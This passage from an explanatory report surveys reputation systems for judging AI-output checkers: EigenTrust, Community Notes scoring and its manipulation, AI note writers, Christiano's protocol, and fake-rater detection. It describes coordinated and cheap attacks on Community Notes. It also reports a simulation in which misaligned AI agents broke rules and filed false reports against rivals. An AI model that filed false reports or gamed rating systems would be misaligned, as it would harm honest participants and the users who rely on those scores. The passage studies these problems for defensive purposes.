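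A hostile buyer can also attack honest sellers by paying them and then leaving bad ratings, which destroy trust along the chain. If a chain can have at most H links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest participants. With chains of up to 16 links, the damage reached the full $15 per dollar in a network designed as the worst case. In the network built from Ethereum payments, the average damage never exceeded about $3.60 per dollar.

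Shorter chains would reduce this damage but would also block more honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between participants in the Ethereum network:

| Longest chain allowed | Chains per payment | Payments approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links | 1 | 13% |
| 6 links | up to 4 | 41% |
| 10 links | up to 8 | 50% |

Another 44% could not have gone through under any setting, because too little trust connected the buyer to the seller. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 participants, the system approved every payment at the most generous setting. A young market would therefore have to turn away many honest sellers to get this protection, and it might lose the business it needs to become denser.

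The limit applies to the amount at risk at any one moment, not to losses over time. New sellers can buy their first trust with a non-refundable fee of the same amount. Suppose a bogus checker pays $5 for $5 of trust. Ten customers then pay it $5 each, one after another, and leave good ratings because they can't tell that the verdicts are worthless. The checker has collected $50, and its limit has risen to $55, because each good rating added $5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fraud can continue when buyers don't notice a failure before the deadline. They suggest deadlines suited to each service, but the buyer of a credence good may never notice a failure.

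### Who chooses the starting set

Trust in these systems depends on the starting set. Kamvar and colleagues wanted participants to police themselves without a central authority, but their method relies on pre-trusted participants, and they left how to choose them to later research. AgentValve assumes that its starting accounts are honest. In both systems, an attacker who controls the starting set does not need false ratings.

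Kamvar and colleagues suggest starting with the network's designers and first users as the trusted raters, because they have little reason to destroy what they have just built. This is plausible for a file-sharing network, but the designers of a market for checkers might also own a checker or earn a fee on each sale. A market's operator would know its raters well, but could have the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had. A regulator or a professional body might have fewer conflicts of interest, but customers would have to trust its choice of raters, and the raters would need enough expertise to judge the checkers.

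The number of pre-trusted raters also matters. Suppose each candidate has an independent 5% chance of secretly working for a bogus group, and no honest participant trusts that group. With one pre-trusted rater, the group has a 5% chance of getting all of the trust. With twenty who share the advance trust equally, there is a 64% chance that at least one is corrupt, but each corrupt rater gives the group only 5% of the trust. The average loss is the same, but a larger set makes a small loss likely and a total loss very unlikely. Kamvar and colleagues prefer a very small set because it is easier to keep cheats out.

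Users could also choose their own starting sets of trusted raters. Traupman says in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* that a reputation system must be fully personalised to be proof against Sybil attacks. Personalisation would also limit the damage from bribery, since an attacker who bribed one user's chosen raters would gain nothing with users who had chosen others. People who disagree about what makes a summary of a political dispute fair could each start from raters who share their standards. A checker's score would then differ from one user to the next, so it would have no single score to advertise.

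The main drawback is that many users know no suitable rater. A tenant may want a service to check an AI-drafted letter to a landlord because they don't know any lawyers. Such users would probably accept the software's default list of raters, which gives the choice back to the software's maker. Users who do choose may pick people who share their mistakes, as Nguyen warns. Prost describes earlier research on a trade-off in which one score for everybody risks a tyranny of the majority, while personal scores risk echo chambers.

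Kamvar and colleagues allow a compromise, in which each participant mixes the common score with its own experience:

personal score = d × common score + (1 − d) × own score

where d is between 0 and 1. A customer who has caught a checker in an error can then avoid it even if everyone else is satisfied. A customer who has never been able to judge a verdict has no experience worth adding and would do better to set d to 1, which means relying entirely on the common starting set. Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* takes a different approach, with a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, so nobody has to name the honest ones in advance.

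## Community Notes: giving raters a reputation of their own

Community Notes, the correction system on X (formerly Twitter), works out which raters to trust from the ratings themselves, whereas EigenTrust needs somebody to choose the first trusted raters. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the successful ones under the posts. Ratings from people with a poor record stop counting. This is a form of meta-level reputation, a score for a rater's reliability that is used to weight their ratings.

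Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. It covers posts of all kinds, not specifically AI outputs. But since September 2025 X has let AI programs write notes too, so its human raters now also judge fact-checks written by AI.

To take part, people need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record on X, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X publishes the software and, after two days, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring.

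### Why one camp's approval is not enough

The software counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula with which it predicts them:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software looks for the values that bring these predictions closest to the real ratings. It infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on their politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that negative values correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. X shows a note if its helpfulness exceeds 0.40, or 0.50 if many raters tag the note with faults such as unreliable sources. In some cases, a note that is already showing stays up until its helpfulness falls below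 0.39.

Suppose 100 raters in camp A have a viewpoint of 0.5 and 10 raters in camp B have a viewpoint of −0.5. The overall mean and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17, which makes 0.34 together. Everyone in A rates a note Helpful and everyone in B rates it Not Helpful. If h is the note's helpfulness and v its viewpoint, the best fit satisfies

1 = 0.34 + h + 0.5v (camp A)

0 = 0.34 + h − 0.5v (camp B)

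and so v = 1 and h = 0.16. The note fails, and another 10,000 supporters from camp A would change neither equation. A second note with slightly less support overall passes easily, because the support comes from both camps:

| | Helpful in camp A | Helpful in camp B | Helpful overall | Note's helpfulness (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 100 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 91% | 0.16 |
| Note with support from both camps | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.56 |

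The real software also pulls its estimates towards zero. This would change the two scores to about 0.2 and 0.45, still on the same sides of the threshold. The pull matters most when camp B doesn't vote. The pull on helpfulness is five times as strong as the pull on viewpoint, so the software attributes more than half of camp A's praise to shared opinions. The note's helpfulness would level off at about 0.29, however many people in camp A approved.

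### How raters gain and lose influence

Under rules Twitter announced in 2022, newcomers start with a rating score of zero and must reach five before they can write notes. They earn points by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes. Writers whose notes repeatedly end up as Not Helpful lose points and may be unable to write for a while.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate filter that discards all of a person's ratings unless at least two-thirds of them match the notes' eventual status. According to the Community Notes documentation, a rating normally counts towards that share only if the person made it before the note first received a status. Otherwise people could build a perfect record by copying decisions that were already public.

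The filter compares raters only with outcomes that the raters themselves produced, so someone who is right when most others are wrong loses standing. A large enough group of dishonest raters can also change the standard they are measured against.

### What a coordinated minority can do

Organised attempts to change ratings already happen. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked the 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note Not Helpful. The note lost its status after about a day, but this doesn't prove that the appeal worked, because other ratings may have contributed. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

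Truong and colleagues measured how large such a group would have to be. They ran X's published software on invented ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters in each run. When about 20% of the raters agreed to mark down helpful notes with one political leaning, they suppressed all of those notes, and notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of the raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

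Dishonest raters who marked down every helpful note, without coordinating, did even more damage. When they made up about 12% of all raters, only unhelpful notes appeared. The two-thirds filter removed most of them below that level, but above it they swayed so many outcomes that their own records looked good.

The public data from June 2025 contains about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 people, though an attack on a single note takes far fewer.

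Selvam and colleagues, four of whose seven authors work on Community Notes for X, studied this easier attack. The attacker's accounts first rate old notes in patterns that make the software assign them different viewpoints. In a simulation, 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each got viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. The accounts then all rate one target note Helpful, and the software treats this as agreement between camps. In X's historical data, fewer than ten such ratings could have lifted 7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached.

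The researchers put the cost of an attack at $30.50 per note, which covers ten phone plans at $3 a month and a few minutes of someone's time. If the attacker had to keep the plans for the six months before an account may rate, the cost would be about $180. They also found that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. If all of a note's supporters hold similar views on one side, a Not Helpful rating from someone further out on that side suggests that approval grows towards the other side.

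X has several defences besides the formula. The software looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side. The attack is designed to meet the last requirement, but an attacker who reuses the same accounts becomes easier to spot.

As a further defence, introduced as part of this research, X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and holds the note back if their score differs too much from its overall score. This works much like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, because attackers can still rate any note but cannot choose which notes X asks them about. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000 per note. This figure comes from the researchers' cost model, not a trial against real attackers.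 The defence can only block notes, so it would not save a good note that attackers had voted down.

### AI programs as note writers

The proposal that preceded the change, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), let both people and language models write notes but reserved the rating for people. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules that X adopted. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and enough of them must do well with a model that predicts human ratings. After that, the number of notes it may publish depends on its record:

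hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes with a status or at least ten ratings

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Notes that the writer deletes still count against it. Of 65 accounts that started the trial, 32 went on to publish.

In June 2026, a single AI writer, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which also runs Community Notes and employs all of the paper's authors. They say it uses the same public interface as other AI writers and has to earn its quota the same way. Over the year to September 2026, the daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose 86%.

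Outside studies differ on whether AI notes do better than human ones, largely because they compare different sets of posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the think tank R Street's study of the first seven months, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have already questioned, where a note is probably more likely to be shown. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

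That comparison put the AI writer at a disadvantage, because most of the human notes had appeared first and collected more ratings. So Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 for helpfulness compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Raters seem to like AI notes at least as much as human ones, but this doesn't show whether the AI notes are more accurate.

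Indicator objects to how few people run the successful AI writers, and says their programs favour certain languages and topics. Even if raters judge every note on its merits, a single dominant writer can leave many subjects uncovered. In June 2026, AI writers proposed no note for 30% of the posts that had a Helpful note.

### Agreement is not ground truth

Community Notes is designed to reward agreement. Keith Coleman, who leads it, said in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that the team wanted notes that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". A note can therefore fail because one camp dislikes it, even if it is accurate, or succeed because both camps share the mistake it makes.

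Defenders can point to outside checks. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Truong and colleagues cite a study of the opposite error, which found that 74% of the misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. Both findings can be true because a system can show few false notes and still withhold many true ones. In the simulations, the software withheld about 30–40% of the helpful notes even when every rater was honest and nobody was polarised.

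Another defence is that withholding a good note does less harm than showing a bad one, because readers are no worse off than if the system did not exist. That holds only if readers don't take a missing note as a sign that the post is accurate. Community Notes endorses only what both camps accept, which partly avoids Nguyen's problem of certifying experts on disputed subjects, but means it endorses less on the most disputed ones. R Street found that X showed only 5.7% of human-written notes about politics.

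The difference between raters' approval and accuracy matters more when AI writes the notes. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters had found helpful, and another model discards drafts that raters would probably reject. This process rewards accuracy to the extent that raters check the sources, and otherwise it rewards persuasive writing. The 97% figure predates the AI writers and covers a field with authoritative sources, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI-written notes on other subjects.

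The method would also be harder to apply to services that check contracts or code, because customers of every political view could agree that a worthless review was helpful.

### Earning trust to spend it

In reputation laundering, a rater builds a reputation with honest reports, then uses it to give weight to false ones. The two-thirds filter allows this, because someone whose first 60 ratings all match the outcomes can follow them with 30 dishonest ones and still count.

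*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested defences in three simulated settings where AI agents competed to market products, answer chatbot users or catch fish from a shared lake. The agents could report rivals for breaking rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. The researchers made half of the agents bad, either by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or by instructing it to win at all costs. Some versions of the instructions also hinted at or ordered misuse of the reports.

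At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The bad agents broke the rules and filed false reports against competitors, even though the harmful training material had nothing to do with reporting. When the bad agents had been trained on this material, the marketing and chatbot simulations lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, these agents reported mostly real offences, probably because rivals who overfished left fewer fish for everyone else.

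The researchers then gave each agent a reputation as a reporter. If v of its reports proved valid and f proved false, its reputation was

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. When agents report a rival, the system adds up their reputations, and once the total reaches 2/3, a small language model examines the rival's behaviour. An agent that alternates true and false reports keeps a reputation of about one half indefinitely, so two such agents can always force an examination by reporting the same rival.

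Ye and Steinhardt's remedy is to penalize a false report more than a true one is rewarded, and to increase the penalty with each false report. With a starting penalty of 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator instead of 1, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table applies the formulas to four records.

| Record | Equal weights | Every false report costs 3 | Cost rises by 3 each time |
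|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 true, 100 false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 100 true, 5 false | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 true, 50 false | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

A fixed penalty lowers the launderer's reputation but lets it settle at 0.25. With a rising penalty, the reputation keeps falling, and after 100 false reports about a hundred such agents would be needed to force one examination. However, the rising penalty also lowers the reputation of honest agents that make occasional mistakes over a long time. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of 21 has a reputation of 0.69 after 105 reports but only 0.21 after 1,050. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. A system meant to run for years would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

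The researchers compared five rules in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, scoring each rule by how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones. The rising penalty came first or second in 11 combinations. A harsher rule, which removed any agent whose report the examining model rejected, came first in five but did worse than random removal in one. Good agents sometimes make mistakes, and this rule treated a single mistake like deliberate abuse.

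Every version except the first depends on the examining model to tell true reports from false ones. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the model directly, but they did not test this. Community Notes has no such examiner, so a stiffer penalty there would also punish honest raters who disagreed with a mistaken majority.

### Separate records for separate topics

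A single score also lets a rater earn trust on one subject and use it on another. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes public records of reliability that would make this harder. A browser tool would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then compare them with primary sources and later events. Readers might learn that someone is reliable on one topic but regularly overpromises on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

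Forethought concedes that people could game such a record by making only safe, boring claims or by deleting those that proved wrong. It suggests also tracking who says interesting things and who deletes statements. It would handle vague claims by averaging over their plausible meanings. Where people dispute the ground truth, users could choose which sources to trust, or the tool could mark the subject as disputed. People with bad records would also have reason to attack the tool, set up rival ones or sue. Forethought's main answer is to publish the method, and perhaps the individual assessments, so that others can audit them.

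If checkers had a separate record for each topic, the owner of an honest citation service could not use its reputation to win trust for bogus code reviews. But each record would rest on less evidence. A checker with 300 verdicts that customers can compare with the truth has only 30 per topic if they are spread evenly over ten topics. A checker could also protect its record by accepting only easy work. A citation checker that handled only famous cases would have a nearly perfect record, but a customer with an obscure case could learn very little from it.

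## Christiano's protocol: learning from results whom to trust

The two-thirds filter in Community Notes does little to stop reputation laundering. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an "influence limiter", a rule that keeps raters from doing noticeably more harm than they have done good. They introduced it in 2007 for websites that recommend films, books or articles. People were already buying and selling votes on one of these sites, Digg.

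### A budget for each rater

The limiter works on the predictions for one user at a time. A recommender system predicts how much the user will like an item, and revises the prediction whenever somebody else rates that item. If the user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards the user's own rating or away from it. Each rater's budget is a small starting allowance plus the error the rater has removed from predictions, minus the error the rater has added. The system reduces the effect of the rater's next rating so that, even in the worst case, the error it adds would not exceed this budget.

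Suppose the item is a checker, and the prediction is the probability that the user will be satisfied with it. The error is the squared distance between the prediction and the result, which is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. The prediction is 0.5, and a new rater's praise would move it to 0.8. If the user is then dissatisfied, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.64, an increase of 0.39. The rater's starting budget allows an increase of only 0.01, so the rater can move the prediction only to about 0.51. If the user is satisfied, the budget nearly doubles. After six such successes it reaches 0.41, which is enough to move the next prediction from 0.5 to 0.8.

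The starting allowance is c/n, where n is the largest number of false identities the system should withstand and c is the total acceptable damage. With c = 10 and n = 1,000, the allowance is 0.01, as in the example, and an attacker with 1,000 identities can add at most 10 to the total error. Protecting against a million identities would cut the allowance to 0.00001, so honest newcomers would need about ten more successes to gain full influence.

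During this slow start, the system discards information from honest raters. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss per rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c, and that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case, because a few ratings aren't enough to distinguish an expert from a lucky guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a robust system has to ignore everybody. This result also applies to personalised recommendations, whereas Cheng and Friedman's theorem covers only rules that treat all identities alike.

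The limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might submit ratings that look harmless but distort how the system interprets later ones, which is easier when the system uses a well-known algorithm. The budget also measures prediction errors, not money, so raters could gain influence on cheap checks and use it on expensive ones.

The larger difficulty for most customers of checkers is that the limiter needs a long history. The same raters have to advise the same user on many decisions, and the user has to learn how each turned out. Few people will try that many checkers, so a practical system would have to pool many customers' experience.

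### Pairs who decide whether to deal

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to do this in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014). In a community of N users, two meet in each of T rounds, and each decides whether to deal with the other. If either refuses, both receive a payoff of 0. If both agree, each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ. Each user sees only their own payoff and reports it to the community.

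A payoff may be weak evidence of the partner's honesty. In Christiano's main example, Alice can give up 1 unit of value to do Bob a favour that is worth slightly more than 1 unit on average, but sometimes brings him a large benefit and sometimes nothing. If Bob reports that he got nothing, the community can't tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying. Similarly, when a customer complains that a checked contract went wrong, outsiders may not know whether the checker was careless or unlucky, or whether the complaint is true.

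An "honest" user is anyone who follows the protocol. The benchmark for a group of honest users is the total payoff they would have received if they had dealt only with one another. They can't do this because they don't know who belongs to the group. The protocol is designed to come close to the benchmark for every possible group at the same time, so people with incompatible tastes can share one system.

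A market for checkers fits a one-sided version of Christiano's protocol, which counts only the customer's payoff. He designed this version for things such as films, restaurants and merchants who accept any customer. In it, the group contains some honest customers and the checkers that serve them well.

The guarantee can also cover deals in which both sides' payoffs count, such as two code reviewers exchanging second opinions. This works if they can pay each other, or if their expected payoffs from dealing with each other are equal. In the second case, the protocol gives each user a balance of credit, which rises when the user gets less out of a deal than the partner and falls when the user gets more. Each deal can change a balance only by a limited percentage, so nobody runs out. Christiano first tried simpler currencies, but attackers could break many of them by hoarding the currency until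 honest users had too little left to trade.

### Cutting and joining

A program called the planner keeps a table P. The entry for users a and b is the probability that they will deal if they meet. All entries start at 1, so the planner initially lets everybody deal with everybody. After each round it updates every entry:

new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P)

The planner removes a share C (the "cut") of the current probability P and adds a share J (the "join") of the missing probability, 1 − P. If P is 0.8, C is 0.1 and J is 0.05, the new value is 0.8 − 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.73. If C and J stayed at these values, P would eventually settle at J/(J + C), or one third. J never falls to zero, so every pair keeps some chance of dealing again.

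A learning algorithm uses all the payoffs reported so far to choose the cuts and joins. It is designed to do as well as the best fixed way of sorting users into groups, where users in the same group are joined and users in different groups are cut. One customer's bad experience with a checker can therefore lower the probability that others will use it. In a large community, two users may never have met, and only a long chain of other people's dealings may connect them.

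The proof considers one particular adjustment for any honest group. Move the probability for each pair inside the group a quarter of the way to 1, and the probability for each pair of a member and an outsider a quarter of the way to 0. Two members with a probability of 0.6 would go to 0.7, and a member and an outsider would go from 0.6 to 0.45. Apart from a small error, the group's payoff would then be

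¾ × actual payoff + ¼ × benchmark.

The adjustment would thus have gained the group a quarter of its shortfall from the benchmark. But the learning algorithm guarantees that no fixed adjustment of this kind would have gained much, so every honest group's shortfall must be small.

The learning guarantee covers adjustments to the previous round's probabilities, but the argument requires a guarantee about adjustments to the current ones. The planner therefore has to change the probabilities slowly, so that they stay close from one round to the next, and this slowness largely determines the size of the loss.

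### How much the group can lose

The guarantee is that, on average over the protocol's random choices, every honest group receives at least

benchmark − O(ρ∛(NT²)).

The O hides a constant factor, which the following figures ignore. Let k = T/N be the number of meetings per user, and let α be the honest group's share of all users. The possible loss per meeting for each honest user is then about

ρ / (α∛k).

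The table gives this loss as a percentage of ρ. The last row gives the most that honest users could earn per meeting by dealing only with one another, assuming that pairs meet at random.

| Meetings per user (k) | 10% honest | 50% honest | 90% honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 20% | 11% |
| 64,000 | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Most they could earn | 10% | 50% | 90% |

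If a tenth of the users are honest, the possible loss after 1,000 meetings each is the entire stake, so the guarantee is worthless. After a million meetings, the possible loss is a tenth of the stake. Honest users could have earned at most that much, because they meet at random and only one partner in ten is honest. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only after more than a million meetings. If half the users are honest, the guarantee is much stronger, and the possible loss after 64,000 meetings is a tenth of the most they could earn.

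These are worst cases, and the protocol might do much better in practice. Users can also propose their own deals, so they don't have to rely on random meetings. Christiano thinks a better protocol or analysis could probably reduce the loss to about ρ√(NT). With 10% honest users, the possible loss would then fall to a tenth of the stake after 10,000 meetings instead of a million. For the favour example, he estimates that such improvements could cut the number of interactions each user needs from tens of thousands to hundreds.

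No protocol can do better than ρ√(NT), apart from constant factors. To prove this, Christiano imagines a world where a fair coin decides whether each deal brings ρ or −ρ. No planner can expect to earn anything there, but someone looking back can always find a group that did well by luck. A user who has dealt 100 times with the same half of the community will typically be about 10ρ ahead or behind, and the group can be chosen to include only those who are ahead. The group's benchmark includes these gains from luck, so every protocol falls short of it. In a real community, some of the differences would reflect skill, but users would still need many results to tell skill from luck.

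### When customers don't notice the damage

Christiano's protocol depends on people's reports of how they fared, and no regulator or set of trusted raters decides whose reports to believe. This suits a service whose failures customers eventually notice. A bogus checker's customers may not notice. Suppose a verdict costs $1 and saves the customer $3 worth of time, while a missed error costs $100. The checker passes everything, and 5% of the outputs are wrong. Its customers really lose an average of $3 per verdict:

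$3 − $1 − 0.05 × $100 = −$3.

If they discover only one missed error in ten, they would honestly report an average gain of $1.50. The planner would then learn to send them back to the bogus checker. The mathematical guarantee would still hold for the reported payoffs, but those payoffs would leave out most of the harm.

Prost encountered a related problem in simulations of a reputation system for scientific papers, where critics staked some of their own reputation on their assessments. The system rarely settled a criticism, because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

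Even customers who notice every error might wait a long time for the guarantee to help them, because the possible loss depends on the largest payoff, not the average. In the example, ρ is about $100. If half the users are honest, it would take 8 million meetings per user to bring the possible loss down to $1 per meeting, the price of a verdict. The bound is weakest for services that guard against rare but expensive errors, as checkers often do.

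The protocol also assumes that each pair reports its results before the next pair meets, but a mistake in a contract may surface two years later, after thousands of other customers have used the same checker.

A customer can also use the protocol only to decide whether to use a particular checker, not to find the best of several hundred. A customer who hires a mediocre checker when an excellent one was available should count that as a loss, but can do so only if they know about the better one.

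### What false identities cost

Christiano assumes verifiable identities and suggests that digital signatures could provide them. Signatures can show that two reports came from the same account but not that two accounts belong to different people, so an attacker can create any number of false identities that satisfy this assumption.

If the number of meetings per user, k, stays the same, each new identity can add a loss of about ρk^(2/3), where ρ is the stake. With a stake of $1 and 1,000 meetings per user, that is about $100. False identities can also deal with one another to increase the number of rounds, T. An eightfold increase would quadruple the honest users' possible loss. Christiano accepts that the bounds are too weak to discourage a Sybil attack.

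As a remedy, he suggests that new users pay a deposit of at least ρ before each deal with an established user and get it back if the deal goes well. In the example above, a new checker would deposit $100 to sell a $1 verdict. An honest newcomer might struggle to raise the money. A bogus checker would get its deposit back whenever the customer failed to notice an error in time.

### Running the protocol

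The algorithm is not distributed, so users can't divide the computation among themselves. Everyone broadcasts their reports, and every honest user runs a copy of the planner on all of them. The planner's main step is an optimisation over a table with 3N rows and 3N columns, where N is the number of users. For a million users, that is 9 trillion entries. Christiano calls the protocol "far from practical", but hopes that random walks like those in EigenTrust could one day replace the optimisation.

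A central operator could run the planner instead. Users would then have to trust the operator, unless it published the reports so that anyone with enough computing power could repeat the calculation, as outsiders can with Community Notes.

The protocol also does not always give honest users an incentive to follow it. When both sides' payoffs count, the partners even out their gains, so each can benefit by understating its own. Someone who lied too much would soon find no partners, but the most profitable behaviour still involves some lying. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem on bargaining implies that no protocol can in general remove this temptation and still meet the guarantee, even with only two users.

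The one-sided version for checkers has no such payments, so customers can't profit by lying in this way. But reporting their results still takes effort and mostly benefits other people.

### Training models to detect fake ratings

Christiano's protocol limits the damage from dishonest users without identifying them, whereas most fraud detection tries to find these users and remove their ratings. Researchers published several new detection methods in 2025 and 2026, but tested them mostly on ratings of films and shop products, not on ratings of checkers.

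In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to detect fake users of recommender systems. Simple filters first select accounts that closely resemble another account or favour unpopular items. The model then uses the titles and descriptions of each selected account's items to assess whether a real person would have chosen them. Across three datasets, it caught an average of 99.4% to 100% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.07% to 0.51% of the genuine users. It also caught at least 96.7% of the fakes from two kinds of attack absent from its training data.

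Even a low rate of false alarms can matter when fakes are rare. Among 10,000 genuine users and 100 fakes, the highest of these rates would produce about 50 false alarms, so a third of the flagged accounts would be genuine. The model also depends on labelled examples. Li and colleagues generated the fakes themselves with six known attack methods, so they knew which accounts were fake. A real platform doesn't have these labels, and its attackers may use unpublished methods.

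Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, showed that other trained detectors can fail badly against a different attack. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score about 50%. The detectors scored 94% to 100% against artificially generated profiles. The researchers then copied real users' histories and added one to three items that the attacker wanted to promote. The scores fell to between 48% and 51% on a large set of film ratings, and fell less on two other datasets.

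The detectors used numerical summaries of the histories rather than the raw histories. These summaries came from a recommender system that records which items people rated but ignores the scores they gave. A copied history produced almost the same summary as the original. Swarup and colleagues proved that if the summaries of fake and genuine accounts are indistinguishable, no detector that relies on them can beat chance.

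A much simpler test, which compared the raw lists of items without any training, scored 92% to 97% against the copies. An attacker might evade this test by mixing the histories of several users. Swarup and colleagues also tried to sort the accounts without labels, but the score was only about 61%, and the resulting groups had little to do with which accounts were fake.

Fake reviewers often work in groups. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, trained a model to detect them from the connections between reviewers and products, using accounts labelled as real or fake. The model was 89.8% accurate on Amazon and 88.3% accurate on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Its accuracy fell to 74.5% on Amazon products with fewer than 50 reviews, which matters here because a new checker would also have few ratings.

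The model was also less accurate when it was used on another platform. After training on Amazon, it was right about 82% of the time on Yelp and about 70% on Xiaohongshu. Adding labels for 5% of the new platform's data helped on both. A market for checkers would therefore probably need its own labelled examples, and somebody would have to decide which of its raters were fake. Any mistakes in those decisions would end up in the model's training data.

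*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that uses neither labels nor training. It first compares an item's recent ratings with its earlier ones, without looking at who wrote them. An unusual change counts as evidence against every account that rated the item in that period, and an unusually normal period counts in those accounts' favour. An honest reviewer may rate an item during an attack once or twice by chance, but accounts that do so repeatedly build up a high suspicion score.

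To test the method, Guo and colleagues planted false five-star ratings among historical Amazon reviews. The method did no better than chance when each false account appeared only once, but when each appeared 16 times, it ranked a false account above a genuine-looking one about 80% of the time. Part of this comparison is unfair, because counting each account's reviews separated the two groups even better. In a stricter test, each false account was paired with one that had exactly the same activity but no manipulated ratings, and the method ranked the false one higher 74% of the time. The method needed no labels, although the researchers needed planted accounts to measure how well it worked.

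An investigator using this method in a stream with about 1.7 million other accounts would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones. Ranking accounts by their number of reviews would have required inspecting only 907, because each planted account had eight reviews and few ordinary accounts had that many. Real attackers could avoid this pattern. They could also use each account only once, and Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such disposable identities. Attackers have little reason to reuse accounts in the ERC-8004 registry, where ratings can cost less than a cent.

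Combining different kinds of evidence makes evasion harder. When Guo and colleagues added a measure of how often the same accounts rated the same items, the score on a mixture of attacks rose to 87%, from 75% for the better single measure. Prost would judge each account by its weakest signal, so that an attacker has to fake all of them. In simulations, this pushed down networks of false identities and colluding groups once their attacks went beyond a small scale, but it also made the ranking of honest accounts a poorer guide to their quality.

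Even a perfect detector would leave in place the sincere five-star ratings of customers who had not noticed a bogus checker's errors.

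## Testing checkers on answers already known

Customers who cannot see a checker's mistakes can test it by planting known errors in the work and seeing whether the checker finds them. They already know the right verdict, so they don't have to wait for a contract to go wrong. A few planted errors can expose a crude fraud. A bogus checker that passes everything misses them all, while a real one that catches 80% of errors would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. The test also needs some items that the customer knows to be clean, because a checker that flags everything would find every planted error.

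### Ann's till

The economist David Rahman turned this kind of test into a contract in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). An earlier version, Rahman (2010), opens with a restaurant owner, Ann, who has no time to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it also gives him no reason to count.

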